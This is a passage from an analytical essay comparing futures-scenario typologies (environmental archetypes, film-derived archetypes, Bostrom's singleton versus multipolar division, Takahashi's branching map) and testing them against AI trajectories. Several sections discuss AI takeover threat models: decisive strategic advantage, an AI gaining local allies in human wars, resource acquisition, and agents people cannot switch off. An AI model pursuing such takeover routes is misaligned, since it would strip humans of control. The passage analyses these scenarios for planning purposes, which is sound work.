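| New sustainability paradigm | 19 |
| Eco-communalism | 18 |
| Breakdown | 3 |

Hunt and colleagues found it reassuring that so many authors, using different methods, arrived at the same six visions, but many of these authors had not worked independently. Members of the Global Scenario Group took part in the United Nations' Global Environment Outlook, whose scenarios appear in the table, and the African Environment Outlook developed its scenarios from four of the group's six. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge both connections, which explain some of the agreement.

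The sorting also can't show what share of all scenarios would fit the six archetypes, because the team does not explain how it got from 450 scenarios to 160. The boundaries between archetypes are not very firm either, since nine scenario names appear under two archetypes. One of these is Technogarden, in which global markets in ecological property encourage green technology. It appears under both policy reform and fortress world, which have little in common.

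Better evidence comes from an earlier review by Morita and colleagues, which Hunt and colleagues use for comparison. It grouped 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999, some of which predate the Global Scenario Group and so could not have been based on its work. Three of the review's four broad groups match the six archetypes well, but the fourth, "High-Tech Optimist", matches none of them. In its 21 scenarios, information technology makes society more individualistic and innovative, or technology solves most of humanity's problems. A set of five archetypes from Natural England, the British government's adviser on nature, also includes a "technological age" with no equivalent in the Global Scenario Group's work.

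Hunt and colleagues reply that a separate technology archetype is probably unnecessary. They argue that all the scenarios involve technology and differ in what leads people to adopt it. In policy reform, regulation gets people to use efficient technology without changing their habits. In the new sustainability paradigm, people want to consume less and adopt technology as a result.

That answer works well for water-saving equipment, which has no effect until somebody installs it, but it is less convincing for AI. People who expect AI systems to make decisions, or to take over the research that produces better AI, think the technology itself could change who is in charge. The 21 unmatched scenarios do not appear from their short descriptions to cover that possibility either, but they are the only ones in the comparison that are mainly about technology.

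### Why eco-communalism dropped out

The team recommended four of the six archetypes: market forces, policy reform, the new sustainability paradigm and fortress world. It limited the set to four because that is about as many scenarios as an audience can easily engage with, and that number still leaves room for detailed analysis.

Dropping breakdown makes sense, because only three of the scenarios matched it and a collapsed society is a poor setting for testing a drainage system. Hunt and colleagues add that breakdown can interrupt any of the other scenarios, with the riots in Los Angeles in the 1990s and in Britain in 2011 as possible examples. But those riots ended within days, and the Global Scenario Group's breakdown could last for decades.

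Eco-communalism has almost as many entries as the new sustainability paradigm, which Hunt and colleagues kept, and they describe it as well adopted in the literature. Unlike the new sustainability paradigm, however, it has no figures from the Global Scenario Group. Hunt and colleagues at first presume that the group produced none because the scenario was too extreme. Later in the paper, they report Raskin's explanation that the group did not want to emphasise a scenario it considered implausible when cross-border interdependence was soaring, except perhaps as an offshoot of another scenario. Raskin added that the figures would have been straightforward to calculate.

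The most decentralised of the six scenarios was dropped because its own creators thought it unlikely. Planners have to exclude some futures as implausible, and communities that make nearly everything for themselves do look implausible in a world of global supply chains. However, Raskin's argument applies only to self-sufficiency. Eco-communalism combines dispersed power with small-scale technology, low growth and very little trade, and interdependence makes the last three less plausible much more than it does the first. Cities or regions could govern themselves and still trade heavily with one another. Even the full set of six scenarios leaves out that possibility, because its only decentralised future is also poor and isolated.

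The original account of eco-communalism had already noted another weakness, which matters more for multipolar worlds: some communities might become aggressive and try to dominate their neighbours. The same question of whether a dispersed arrangement lasts arises equally for villages, great powers and AI systems.

Leaving out eco-communalism also leaves an empty quadrant in one of Hunt and colleagues' diagrams. The diagram places scenarios on a grid, with one axis running from global to regional and the other from solidarity to self-interest. Market forces is global and self-interested, policy reform and the new sustainability paradigm both combine a global outlook with solidarity, and fortress world is regional and self-interested. Only eco-communalism combines a regional outlook with solidarity. Yet Hunt and colleagues consider the set's greatest advantage to be that it can be mapped onto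 any pair of axes with a scenario in every quadrant. The recommended four fail that test on this grid, and the only regional future left among them is fortress world, which is a bad one.

Fortress world has become a very broad category. It includes National Enterprise, a British scenario in which countries seek self-reliance and security in a more fragmented world. An earlier study had compared that scenario to Switzerland. The category also includes Keep it Local, in which nations feed and provide for themselves. Neither description requires an impoverished majority outside the walls. Morita and colleagues similarly classify as pessimistic all nine scenarios in their review in which the world deteriorates into antagonistic regional blocs. People sorting scenarios in this field have tended to treat a world of separate powers as one that is going wrong.

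### Six archetypes from 140 films

Fergnani first tried to extract archetypes from texts in *Extracting scenario archetypes* (Fergnani and Jackson, 2019). In a case study on the future of work, the two researchers used an algorithm to search documents about the future for information belonging to each of Dator's four futures, then wrote it up as four scenarios. They report that the method saves a great deal of time without lowering the quality of the scenarios, and that it found rich material specific to each archetype. This suggests that the four categories are distinct enough for an algorithm to work with. It can't show that they are complete, because the researchers supplied the categories and the algorithm could not add a fifth.

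The film project dropped that starting point. In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) objected that Dator's method was widely used and hardly questioned, although nobody had used scientific methods to test rigorously whether so few categories could account for the variety of futures that people imagine. They analysed 140 science fiction films set in the future, using grounded theory. Researchers using this approach start without fixed categories, label the features that recur in their material, group the labels, and keep comparing and regrouping until a small number of categories covers what they have seen.

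The research identified six archetypes. Cherryflava's blog post about it, *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, quotes their definitions and gives a film for each, though Cherryflava may have chosen some of the films.

- Growth and Decay. Corporations grow until they run policing and public infrastructure, and governments are absent or sidelined. Technology keeps advancing, but living conditions or shared values decline. The film is *Ready Player One*.
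- Threats and New Hopes. Life is much as it is today until a catastrophe threatens humanity, and governments and armies cooperate on a plan of rescue. The film is *Transcendence*.
- Wasteworlds. The catastrophe has already happened. Survivors live in scattered tribes, trade by barter, and suffer under outlaws and local tyrants. The film is *Mad Max: Fury Road*.
- The Powers That Be. Humanity recovers quickly from a catastrophe, but a dictatorship takes over, supposedly to prevent another one. It keeps advanced technology to itself and uses it to control people, some of whom rebel. The film is *Aeon Flux*.
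- Disarray. Neither the economy nor the climate has been transformed, but crime, war, poverty, infertility or disease plagues the world, and soldiers and police matter more than firms. The film is *Children of Men*.
- Inversion. Humans no longer dominate the planet, because a superior civilisation, agent or organism has overtaken or subjugated them. The film is *A Quiet Place*.

The researchers intend the archetypes as predetermined images that a group applies to its own organisation or question and to the forces driving change there. The films give participants a background they can picture. Cherryflava thinks this is particularly useful in companies, where people may hesitate to suggest a future their colleagues would consider wild.

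For AI, the set has one clear advantage over Dator's, which is that worlds ruled by machines have their own archetype, Inversion. Dator's transformation category groups them with worlds in which machines serve people. Inversion usually involves aliens, but its definition covers any superior agent, including a subtle one such as a supervisor that humans ought not to interfere with. Concentrated human rule appears in The Powers That Be when a state holds the power and in Growth and Decay when corporations do. Disorder appears in Disarray and, after a catastrophe, in Wasteworlds.

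It is more doubtful whether the project tested Dator's four categories. Five of the six archetypes are close to them. Growth and Decay is a version of continued growth, The Powers That Be is discipline imposed by force, Inversion is one kind of transformation, and Wasteworlds and Disarray are two kinds of collapse. Only Threats and New Hopes is hard to place, because its outcome is still open. Readers could take this as support for Dator's scheme or as a sign that four categories are too few, depending on whether they already liked the scheme.

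Grounded theory produces categories but does not measure how well they fit, so it cannot show which of the two sets is better. To compare them, independent coders would have to sort a new sample of films, or preferably of something other than films, using each set in turn. The better set would be the one that left fewer cases unplaced and on which the coders agreed more often.

### What films leave out

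Film-makers choose futures that make good stories. The Pudding's (2024) analysis of highly rated science fiction quotes the novelist Michael Crichton: "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." It describes a pattern in which people have already ruined the world and the heroes try to repair it. It also finds that today's science fiction is likely to comment on current problems such as runaway capitalism. Archetypes taken from films will therefore reflect what worried audiences when the films came out, as well as longer-run possibilities.

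*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* adds that most science fiction exists to entertain, and that a story's logic may ignore how real societies behave. Its example is Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, which technical papers sometimes cite as a negative vision of AI.

The most thorough critic is the novelist and researcher Lee, whose article *Beyond archetypes* (2021) appeared a year after the film study. Lee counts references to catastrophic change in five of the six archetypes and notes how often they set a dominant power against rebellious individuals. Only three of the definitions strictly require a catastrophe that has happened or is about to happen. But the other three involve decay, disorder or subjugation, and none of the six describes a world that is going reasonably well, so Lee's general point stands.

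Lee also quotes two reviewers who say that science fiction about technological projects tends to follow the thriller format, which reduces a complicated network of people and things to a few heroes, villains and bureaucrats. This may explain why the set has no multipolar archetype. A balance among three blocs and thousands of firms depends on many decisions by people who never meet, which gives a screenwriter little to work with unless the balance is about to break down or one party is about to win.

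The sample is also culturally limited. All the films mentioned in this section are in English, and most are American. *Beyond Star Trek*, a 2026 study of Latin American science fiction, treats the genre as cultural commentary rather than prediction. If that is right, a different film industry could produce different archetypes. Fergnani and Song wanted to uncover the "full range of images of the future in human imagination", and 140 films from any one tradition would be a narrow basis for that.

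Some evidence suggests that familiar films limit what people imagine when nobody shows them an archetype. *Instant Futures* collected 88 stories by students about undesirable futures and found recurring motifs from science fiction, such as a polluted world or a nuclear apocalypse. It sorted the stories into seven categories, five of them named after popular works, including *Wall-E*. The other two were for rarer influences and for stories with no visible science fiction. The students wrote only about undesirable futures, so the study offers little evidence of how they would imagine good ones.

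Images that participants already know are easy to work with, which helps in a short workshop. But Dator used archetypes to loosen people's assumptions, and an image that participants would have thought of anyway will not loosen them much.

Lee mainly objects to archetypes as such. The film study puts *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* together in Growth and Decay, and Lee argues that this loses whatever is distinctive about each of them. That is plainly true for a film critic. Any sorting discards detail, so for a planner the loss matters only if it affects a decision. Here it does, because *Blade Runner* and *Her* both have powerful firms and advanced technology but differ completely in whether humans control the machines. In *Blade Runner*, a corporation manufactures artificial people for slave labour, while in *Her*, AI systems sold as personal assistants outgrow their users and leave.

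Lee's alternative is to study one literary novel closely, in this case Alan Hollinghurst's *The Stranger's Child*, in which a Victorian country house has elaborate domes in the dining-room ceiling. One heir loves the house, another boxes the domes in, and a teacher rediscovers them decades later. Lee turns this into four linked scenes about a smart mirror. In a family that doesn't own one, one member longs for it and another resents it. The family that does own one eventually puts it away in a garage, and a later generation rediscovers it and perhaps finds it charming. These scenes resemble the actual history of most products more than any of the six archetypes does. Lee cites the historian David Edgerton, who points out that most innovations fail and that people who think about technology pay too much attention to invention and too little to use.

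This is a useful corrective for AI, because films are rarely about technologies that disappoint or that people use in ways nobody planned. But close reading of a novel doesn't help a planner decide which other futures to consider, which is where archetypes are strongest. Lee's four scenes follow one product through one chain of events. Lee concedes that abstractions are to some extent inevitable, and that any closed set of examples will tend to become archetypes too.

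Fergnani and Song's original paper already contained part of their answer. Lee reports that they meant their archetypes to be more nuanced than earlier ones and wanted users to combine them with the driving forces at work in a particular place. On this view, users start from an archetype and restore the detail. That answers the complaint about lost detail but not the one about missing futures, because users can only elaborate the six worlds they receive.

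### Four methods on one subject

The different subject matter of the environmental scenarios and the films may be enough to explain why the two sets of archetypes differ, but the method used also affects the results. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, two practising futurists, demonstrated this in *Roads Less Travelled* (2009) by applying four scenario methods to the same material on the future of civil society. FoAM, an arts organisation, reproduces much of their conclusion in its online guide *Scenario Methods*.

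The four methods were the two-by-two grid, a set of archetypes, causal layered analysis, and the Manoa approach. Causal layered analysis starts with the way people commonly describe an issue and works down through its social causes to the worldviews and myths underneath. The Manoa approach comes from Dator's university but is separate from his four futures. Participants choose three to five emerging issues, trace the consequences of each, and then ask how the consequences would affect one another. The approach aims for surprising futures at least 25 years away.

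The four methods led to different stories and insights, and participants experienced them differently. The grid consistently produced four outcomes for one issue at one scale. Causal layered analysis led to conversations about people's underlying assumptions, and the Manoa approach produced varied detail at every level of society. Archetypes ensured that participants considered a specified range of worldviews. Curry and Schultz concluded that no single method was adequate for every purpose and recommended combining them.

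They called the comparison exploratory, and one trial on one subject can't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the participants. Still, the differences they describe follow from how each method works, so they would probably recur. A grid will include a multipolar world if the planners choose dispersed power as an axis, and a set of archetypes will include one if its writers put it in. The Manoa approach could produce one unintentionally, for instance by combining cheap AI with weakening central governments, but it could just as easily miss it.

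### Where the trajectories and the test world go

The table places the nine trajectories in both sets, using all six of the Global Scenario Group's scenarios.

| Trajectory | Global Scenario Group | Film archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | Market forces, though nothing marks the plateau | No good place |
| Slow diffusion under existing institutions | Market forces or policy reform; clear | Growth and Decay, but only if firms sideline governments |
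| Negotiated halt | Policy reform; fair | Threats and New Hopes; fair |
| Fast takeoff, one human-led power dominant | Fortress world, but only if that power is oppressive | The Powers That Be, but only if that power is oppressive |
| Takeover by an AI system | No place | Inversion; clear |
| Power grab by a few people | Fortress world; fair | The Powers That Be, or Growth and Decay if firms do it; clear |
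| Lasting competition among AI-equipped powers | Market forces or fortress world; split | No good place |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Market forces at first, then no place | Growth and Decay at first, Inversion later; split |
| War or collapse | Breakdown; clear | Wasteworlds or Disarray; clear |

Policy reform suits a negotiated halt because it describes governments finding unusual political will to constrain the economy for a common purpose, although in the original scenario that purpose was sustainability. Threats and New Hopes also suits it, because governments unite against a shared danger. But a film can end when the danger passes, while a halt to AI development would have to hold for years afterwards.

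The environmental scenarios cover ordinary economic change well but have no category for an AI system that takes control. The films have an archetype for AI rule but none for ordinary life with a useful technology. A planner who combined the two sets, as Curry and Schultz recommend, would still have no good category for a dominant power that governs decently, or for several powers that compete without destroying one another. A planner who kept only the four scenarios that Hunt and colleagues recommend would also lose the category for war and collapse.

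The test world has three blocs, many firms and great numbers of AI agents. Its place in the Global Scenario Group's set depends on whether one classifies it by the stories or by the grid. By the stories, it is a conventional world. Its rapid growth and powerful firms suggest market forces, and the treaty on AI adds an element of policy reform. It fits fortress world poorly, because that scenario has a weak economy and a destitute majority, and the test world's description includes neither.

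On the grid, the same world belongs at the regional end, since the blocs are separate powers with no global authority above them. The treaty shows some solidarity, but the blocs also hold one another in check by force, so on balance they are self-interested. That puts the test world, a prosperous balance of power, in the same quadrant as fortress world, a tyranny. The grid does reflect how many powers there are, because the test world would move to the global half if a single world government replaced the blocs. That change made no difference in Dator's scheme.

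Growth and Decay is the film archetype closest to the test world, since both have fast technological progress and firms that own essential infrastructure. But governments in Growth and Decay are absent or sidelined, whereas the test world's blocs hold most of the military power and no firm could replace them. The test world as described also shows no sign of decay. It would become Disarray if the blocs went to war, and The Powers That Be if one bloc conquered the others and ruled as a dictatorship. None of the six film archetypes describes the test world while the balance between the blocs holds.

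## Bostrom's division between one dominant power and several

Growth, collapse and the other archetypes describe how a society fares, but writers on AI safety more often ask how many powers decide what happens. Most of them use terms that Nick Bostrom introduced. He calls a single agency in charge of the world a singleton, and an outcome with no such agency multipolar.

The terms have spread, and their meanings have changed a little. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single AGI that controls everything with a long period in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist, and notes that until recently most discussion of AI assumed the single AGI. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, counts superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people), whereas Bostrom counts decision-makers at the top of the world order, human or machine.

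### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

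Bostrom's singleton could take many forms. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He also includes two worlds with no ruler or capital, one whose advanced cultures have all come to hold the same basic values and one in which everybody follows a single moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could limit itself to guaranteeing security.

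A singleton can therefore contain widely dispersed power. Bostrom compares such a world to a liberal democracy, in which many independent people pursue their own goals under one state. A world federation with strong local government would be a singleton, but it might give ordinary people more say than a multipolar world of three empires with absolute rulers.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for resources in space that wastes most of what the competitors are fighting over. But a failure by a singleton affects everyone. Competitors may overtake a badly governed state, its citizens may leave, and its reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it in these ways. Bostrom thinks that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form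 one eventually. His definition is broad enough to include a shared moral code, which makes this prediction easier to fulfil.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connects AI to the singleton through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group. One can set out the argument as five premises:

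1. One project begins its takeoff before the others. In Bostrom's historical examples of technological races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead.
2. The takeoff is fast compared with that lead, because at some point the AI system contributes more to its own improvement than its human developers do.
3. Rivals cannot buy, steal or rediscover the leader's advances in time.
4. The gap in capability that results is large enough for world domination, and so gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
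5. The leader uses its advantage to form a singleton and stops anybody else from catching up.

The speed of the takeoff has attracted the most argument. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk. In a passage Grace quotes, Hanson says that he never saw one reasonable AI design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. If so, no project is likely to get far ahead of the others just by finding a better design.

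*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because each consideration matters only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post for the same reading group, argues that Bostrom needs to estimate how much more effort AI would add and when, since the effort going into many kinds of projects rises all the time without any of them taking over the world. These objections leave a fast takeoff possible but remove most of the reason to treat it as the default.

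In a contribution to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenges the idea that greater capability leads to domination. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everybody else. He adds in a comment that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The required increase shrinks as budgets grow, so a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same size.

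One reader replied that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a suddenly dominant firm's assets than to be defeated by it. Others cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Critics of the example pointed to disease and the many local people who joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI system could have local allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests show that a small group can sometimes defeat a large empire, but two cases are too few to establish how often that happens, and they are weak evidence about defenders who have had years of warning.

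Another difficulty, which Grace raises, is that all the copies of an AI system might together be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would direct different copies. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

The last premise is that the leader would act on its advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to exploit such an advantage, partly because people avoid risks that could destroy them. That reason does not apply if a cautious government is directing an obedient AI system, so the premise fits a takeover by AI better than domination by a state. But a state already has an army and territory, so it could turn capability into power more easily. *The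 free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, makes the strongest form of the claim about states, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two projects each double in capability every T months, and one is L months ahead. After t months, the leader is at 2^(t/T) times its starting level. The follower is where the leader was L months earlier, at 2^((t − L)/T) times that same level. The leader is therefore 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

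| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 64 |
| 1 month | 16 | 4,096 |
| Half a month | 256 | About 17 million |

The elapsed time t has dropped out of the formula, so if both projects grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. Its size depends on how many times capability doubles during the lead. A ratio of 10,000 takes a little over 13 doublings. A four-month lead produces that ratio only if capability doubles about every nine days, and a two-year lead only if it doubles about every 55 days.

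Growth rates may also change during the race. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader completes four doublings in seven and a half months and is 16 times as capable as when it started. A follower that began four months later has not finished its first doubling. This is why Bostrom thinks the first project could win decisively even if a second begins its takeoff before the first has finished. Under this model, capability would become infinite after eight months, so something must slow the growth before then.

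Under the opposite assumption, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Bostrom (2009) notes in *The Future of Humanity* that sceptics of an intelligence explosion say researchers make the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. If the first doubling again takes four months and the lead is again four months, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, the ratio falls from 2 after four months to about 1.4 after twelve and 1.2 after twenty-eight. The same lead in months can therefore end in domination or near equality, depending on how doubling times change.

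Theft can shorten the lead. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated them and could take whatever it wanted. If a rival had a stolen copy running within two weeks, a four-month lead would shrink to half a month, and with a doubling time of one month, the ratio between leader and rival would drop from 16 to 1.4. The thief would need enough computing power to use the copy. Bostrom had argued that even a project that closely monitored its rival might take months to change its own approach. That is plausible for adopting research methods but much less so for copying a finished system.

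The formula also measures capability, and power may grow far more slowly. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that many problems need polynomially or exponentially more computation as they get larger, so extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic benefit. If each further step of lookahead doubles the computation needed, a leader with sixteen times its rival's computing power can see only four steps further. That may be enough to win a game of chess, but it is much less clear that it would win a war against opponents with nuclear weapons.

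### How several powers might still become one

Even if no single power wins during the takeoff, one of the surviving powers could become dominant through a later breakthrough. Bostrom also describes how powers might merge peacefully if arms races and similar problems became severe enough. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He finds further support in the historical progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. The more recent record is mixed, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

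His stronger argument is that multipolarity ends more easily than a singleton does. A singleton with good surveillance might suppress every internal challenge and last forever, while a multipolar world runs some risk in every decade that one power will dominate the others or that the powers will merge. If that risk were a constant 5% per decade, multipolarity would more likely than not end within 140 years.

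The risk need not stay constant, though. Bostrom uses the same reasoning against the idea that civilisation could collapse and recover indefinitely, but adds that such a pattern can persist if the chance of breaking out of it falls towards zero fast enough. A balance of power could persist in this way if defence kept getting easier relative to attack. Some technologies might help, and Bostrom mentions that cryptography could obstruct singletons that rely on central control.

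### The economy of a multipolar world

A singleton's behavior depends mainly on its goals. Predicting a multipolar world also requires knowing how its members interact, which *Superintelligence* analyzes mostly using economics. Bostrom assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, introduced quickly, with little regulation and secure property rights.

Most importantly, the owners of these substitutes can copy them. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom uses the example of uploads, which are human minds scanned in detail and run as software. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, and the copy would have all the original's skills from the start. A population that doubled every day would grow from one to more than a billion in 30 days. Computing power would limit this growth, since each copy needs hardware to run on.

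Wages then fall towards the cost of running a copy. Suppose a human earns $30 an hour, and the hardware and electricity for an equally good upload cost $1 an hour. The owner of the first upload makes up to $29 an hour in profit, so owners run more copies, and the extra supply lowers the wage until another copy is no longer worth running. A human cannot live on $1 an hour. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, including the owners of the digital workers.

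Competition among lineages, groups of copies descended from one original, could keep the digital workers poor as well. If new copies draw on a common pool of resources, the lineages that copy themselves most take most of the pool, and the population grows until each worker has only enough to survive. Bostrom notes that this pressure weakens if whoever makes a copy has to provide for it.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed description of such a world, in which no government or machine rules everyone. Its "ems" are emulations of human brains, most of them copied from the few hundred people best suited to the work. They live in a few dense cities, typically run much faster than human brains, and earn little more than it costs to run them. Copies of the same person form clans, which take over many functions of families and firms. The economy doubles roughly every month,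 and biological humans are retired and live on their investments.

Hanson's scenario depends on brain emulations ("ems") arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. His predictions about the clans and inner life of ems hold only if their minds resemble ours. But his argument about wages assumes only capable workers that are cheap to copy, so it would apply equally to AI agents unlike humans.

Critics have answered that falling wages need not mean poverty. Humans would begin the transition owning almost everything, and even a small investment would soon be worth a great deal in such a fast-growing economy. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws in dealing with one another. But protecting property would not help people who own only their ability to work. Hanson's argument also assumes that powerful ems could not deny humans the law's protection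 while keeping it for themselves.

Redistribution could help those without capital. If world output rose a hundredfold, a 1% tax on it would raise as much as the whole world produces today. Governments could also give all citizens a portfolio of shares when they reach adulthood, starting before labour lost its value. Such a rich world would have enough money for this, but governments would have to be able to collect it. A country that taxed its digital workers heavily might grow more slowly than its rivals, or the workers' owners might move their copies abroad.

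Agreements between the powers are therefore the most important of the replies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives agreements to share power after AGI as an example of a solution that people cannot simply leave to a superintelligence. The powers could agree on a common tax rate, for example, or a limit on copying. But an agreement that set taxes everywhere and included the means to punish any power that broke it would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Part of the pessimism about multipolar worlds therefore comes from how worlds are classified, since one that solved its problems through strong common enforcement would no longer count as multipolar.

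*The polarity problem* takes a more favourable view of multipolar worlds, arguing that humans are less likely to lose power if there are several superintelligences than if there is one. But in the economy Bostrom describes, people could lose their income without anybody taking over, and some writers think the interaction of many systems could itself be catastrophic.

### A branching map

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, expanded the division into four scenarios in 2018 and published an English version in 2023. He added two cases in which technology never permits a singleton, and asked what would lead to each scenario.

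| Scenario | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | AI stays below human level and needs human instructions | Autonomy proves unattainable or too expensive |
| Ecosystem | Many interdependent agents operate, and people cannot switch them off | Technical limits stop every agent short of a decisive advantage |
| Multipolar | Agents stall before any gains a decisive advantage, although one still could | Treaties, politics or rivalry among the agents hold them back |
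| Singleton | One agent gains a decisive advantage | The agent overcomes or avoids all the constraints |

Takahashi identifies six constraints that determine the branches:

- Autonomy. A system must cope with unfamiliar situations without human instructions. Nobody yet knew what this would cost.
- Self-improvement. A system can improve itself much more easily if it consists of modules that it can redesign one at a time. Whether human-level intelligence divides up in this way was untested.
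- Energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. This does not rule out an affordable device that computes as much as a human brain, but going far beyond that on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy.
- Hardware. New physical components require experiments, which cannot run faster than the processes they investigate.
- Relative advantage. Because extra computing power adds so little foresight, an agent needs orders of magnitude more of it than any rival to be safe from being outwitted.
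- Locality. Signals cannot travel faster than light. A message to the other side of the world takes at least 67 milliseconds, so an agent spread over the planet reacts more slowly to local events than a rival on the spot. Placing copies everywhere helps only partly, because the copies then have to agree.

The constraint on autonomy separates the upper bound scenario from the others. Technical limits on improvement then separate the ecosystem scenario from the two in which a singleton is possible. Takahashi suggests that which of those two occurs may depend on whether designers can restrain the agents' tendency to acquire resources.

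Takahashi also defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, requiring an agent to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. He assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power settle back into equilibrium. Accepting these assumptions means accepting much of what Bostrom's critics say about diffusion. Takahashi allows one main exception, a "frozen accident", in which an agent gains a temporary lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others recover.

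Bostrom calls a world multipolar if nobody takes it over. Takahashi's main definition is narrower because it also requires that the agents have stalled. Three powers that kept improving their AI systems at the same pace for a century would be multipolar by Bostrom's definition but would not clearly fit Takahashi's. Takahashi's abstract describes a broader category, in which interaction among the agents can be what holds them back.

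The multipolar scenario is also hard to distinguish from the ecosystem scenario. Takahashi concedes that his multipolar scenario could be a subcategory of the ecosystem, made up of superintelligences, and that the only difference is whether some agent could still gain a decisive advantage. People in either world might see the same firms, agents and treaties. To tell which world they were in, they would have to know what AI could have done without restraints.

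### Long-run typologies that do not count powers

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts futures by their level of technological and economic development over very long periods, rather than by the number of powers. His four families of scenarios are extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In a posthuman condition, basic facts of human life, such as population size, life expectancy or control over sensory experience, have changed radically. This does not require changes to human biology.

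Bostrom considers both a permanent plateau and endless recurrent collapse increasingly unlikely over longer periods, while the cumulative probabilities of extinction and of reaching posthumanity can only rise.

The number of powers may affect whether humanity stays on a plateau. Humanity might stay there because it chose to stop developing technology, but something would then have to prevent every country and underground movement from continuing, possibly for tens of thousands of years. It is hard to see what could do this except a singleton. Bostrom adds that the surveillance or mind control needed might change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman anyway.

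Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, propose a similar set, in which civilisation may stay broadly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change course through radical technology, or expand into space. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of long-term astronomical processes. Although Hanson co-wrote the paper, its categories do not separate his crowded em economy from a world under one machine ruler. Both would count as technological transformation in this set, and as posthumanity in Bostrom's.

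This may be the right choice for questions about the next million years, where it matters more whether anyone survives than who governs them. It is less useful to a government deciding this decade whether to race for AGI or negotiate, because both policies might lead to a posthuman future and differ mostly in who would control it.

### The nine trajectories and the test world

| Trajectory | Bostrom's division | Takahashi's map |
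|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | Multipolar by default; nothing marks the plateau | Upper bound or ecosystem, depending on the level reached |
| Slow diffusion under existing institutions | Multipolar by default; nothing marks the pace | Ecosystem; fair |
| Negotiated halt | Multipolar, unless one body can enforce it on everyone | Multipolar; fair |
| Fast takeoff, one human-led power dominant | Singleton; clear | Singleton, though the map does not show who controls the agent |
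| Takeover by an AI system | Singleton; clear | Singleton; clear |
| Power grab by a few people | Singleton if it is worldwide; otherwise multipolar | No place |
| Lasting competition among AI-equipped powers | Multipolar; clear | Multipolar or ecosystem; split |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Either, most easily multipolar | Ecosystem; fair |
| War or collapse | No good place | No good place |

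Bostrom's division clearly classifies three trajectories that Dator's scheme splits between categories: domination by one human-led power, takeover by AI, and lasting competition. It does this by ignoring most other features of a future. A plateau, slow diffusion and gradual disempowerment can all be multipolar, as can a planet of starving survivors with no government. The singleton category is just as mixed, since it includes both a benevolent world republic and a machine that has killed everyone.

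Takahashi's map separates some cases that Bostrom groups together, such as AI that never becomes autonomous and AI on which society has come to depend. Its ecosystem scenario, in which people cannot switch off AI agents because too much relies on them, also describes gradual disempowerment better than anything in the archetype sets. But the map is organized by the abilities of AI agents, so it omits the case of a dictator whose machines obey him perfectly.

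The test world, with its three blocs and many firms and AI agents, is multipolar by Bostrom's definition because nobody in it could dominate the rest. The treaty on AI does not make it a singleton because, as described, it creates no authority that could set taxes, allocate territory or defend the treaty against a bloc that leaves. If one world government replaced the three blocs, the world would no longer be multipolar, even if the economy, firms and AI agents stayed the same.

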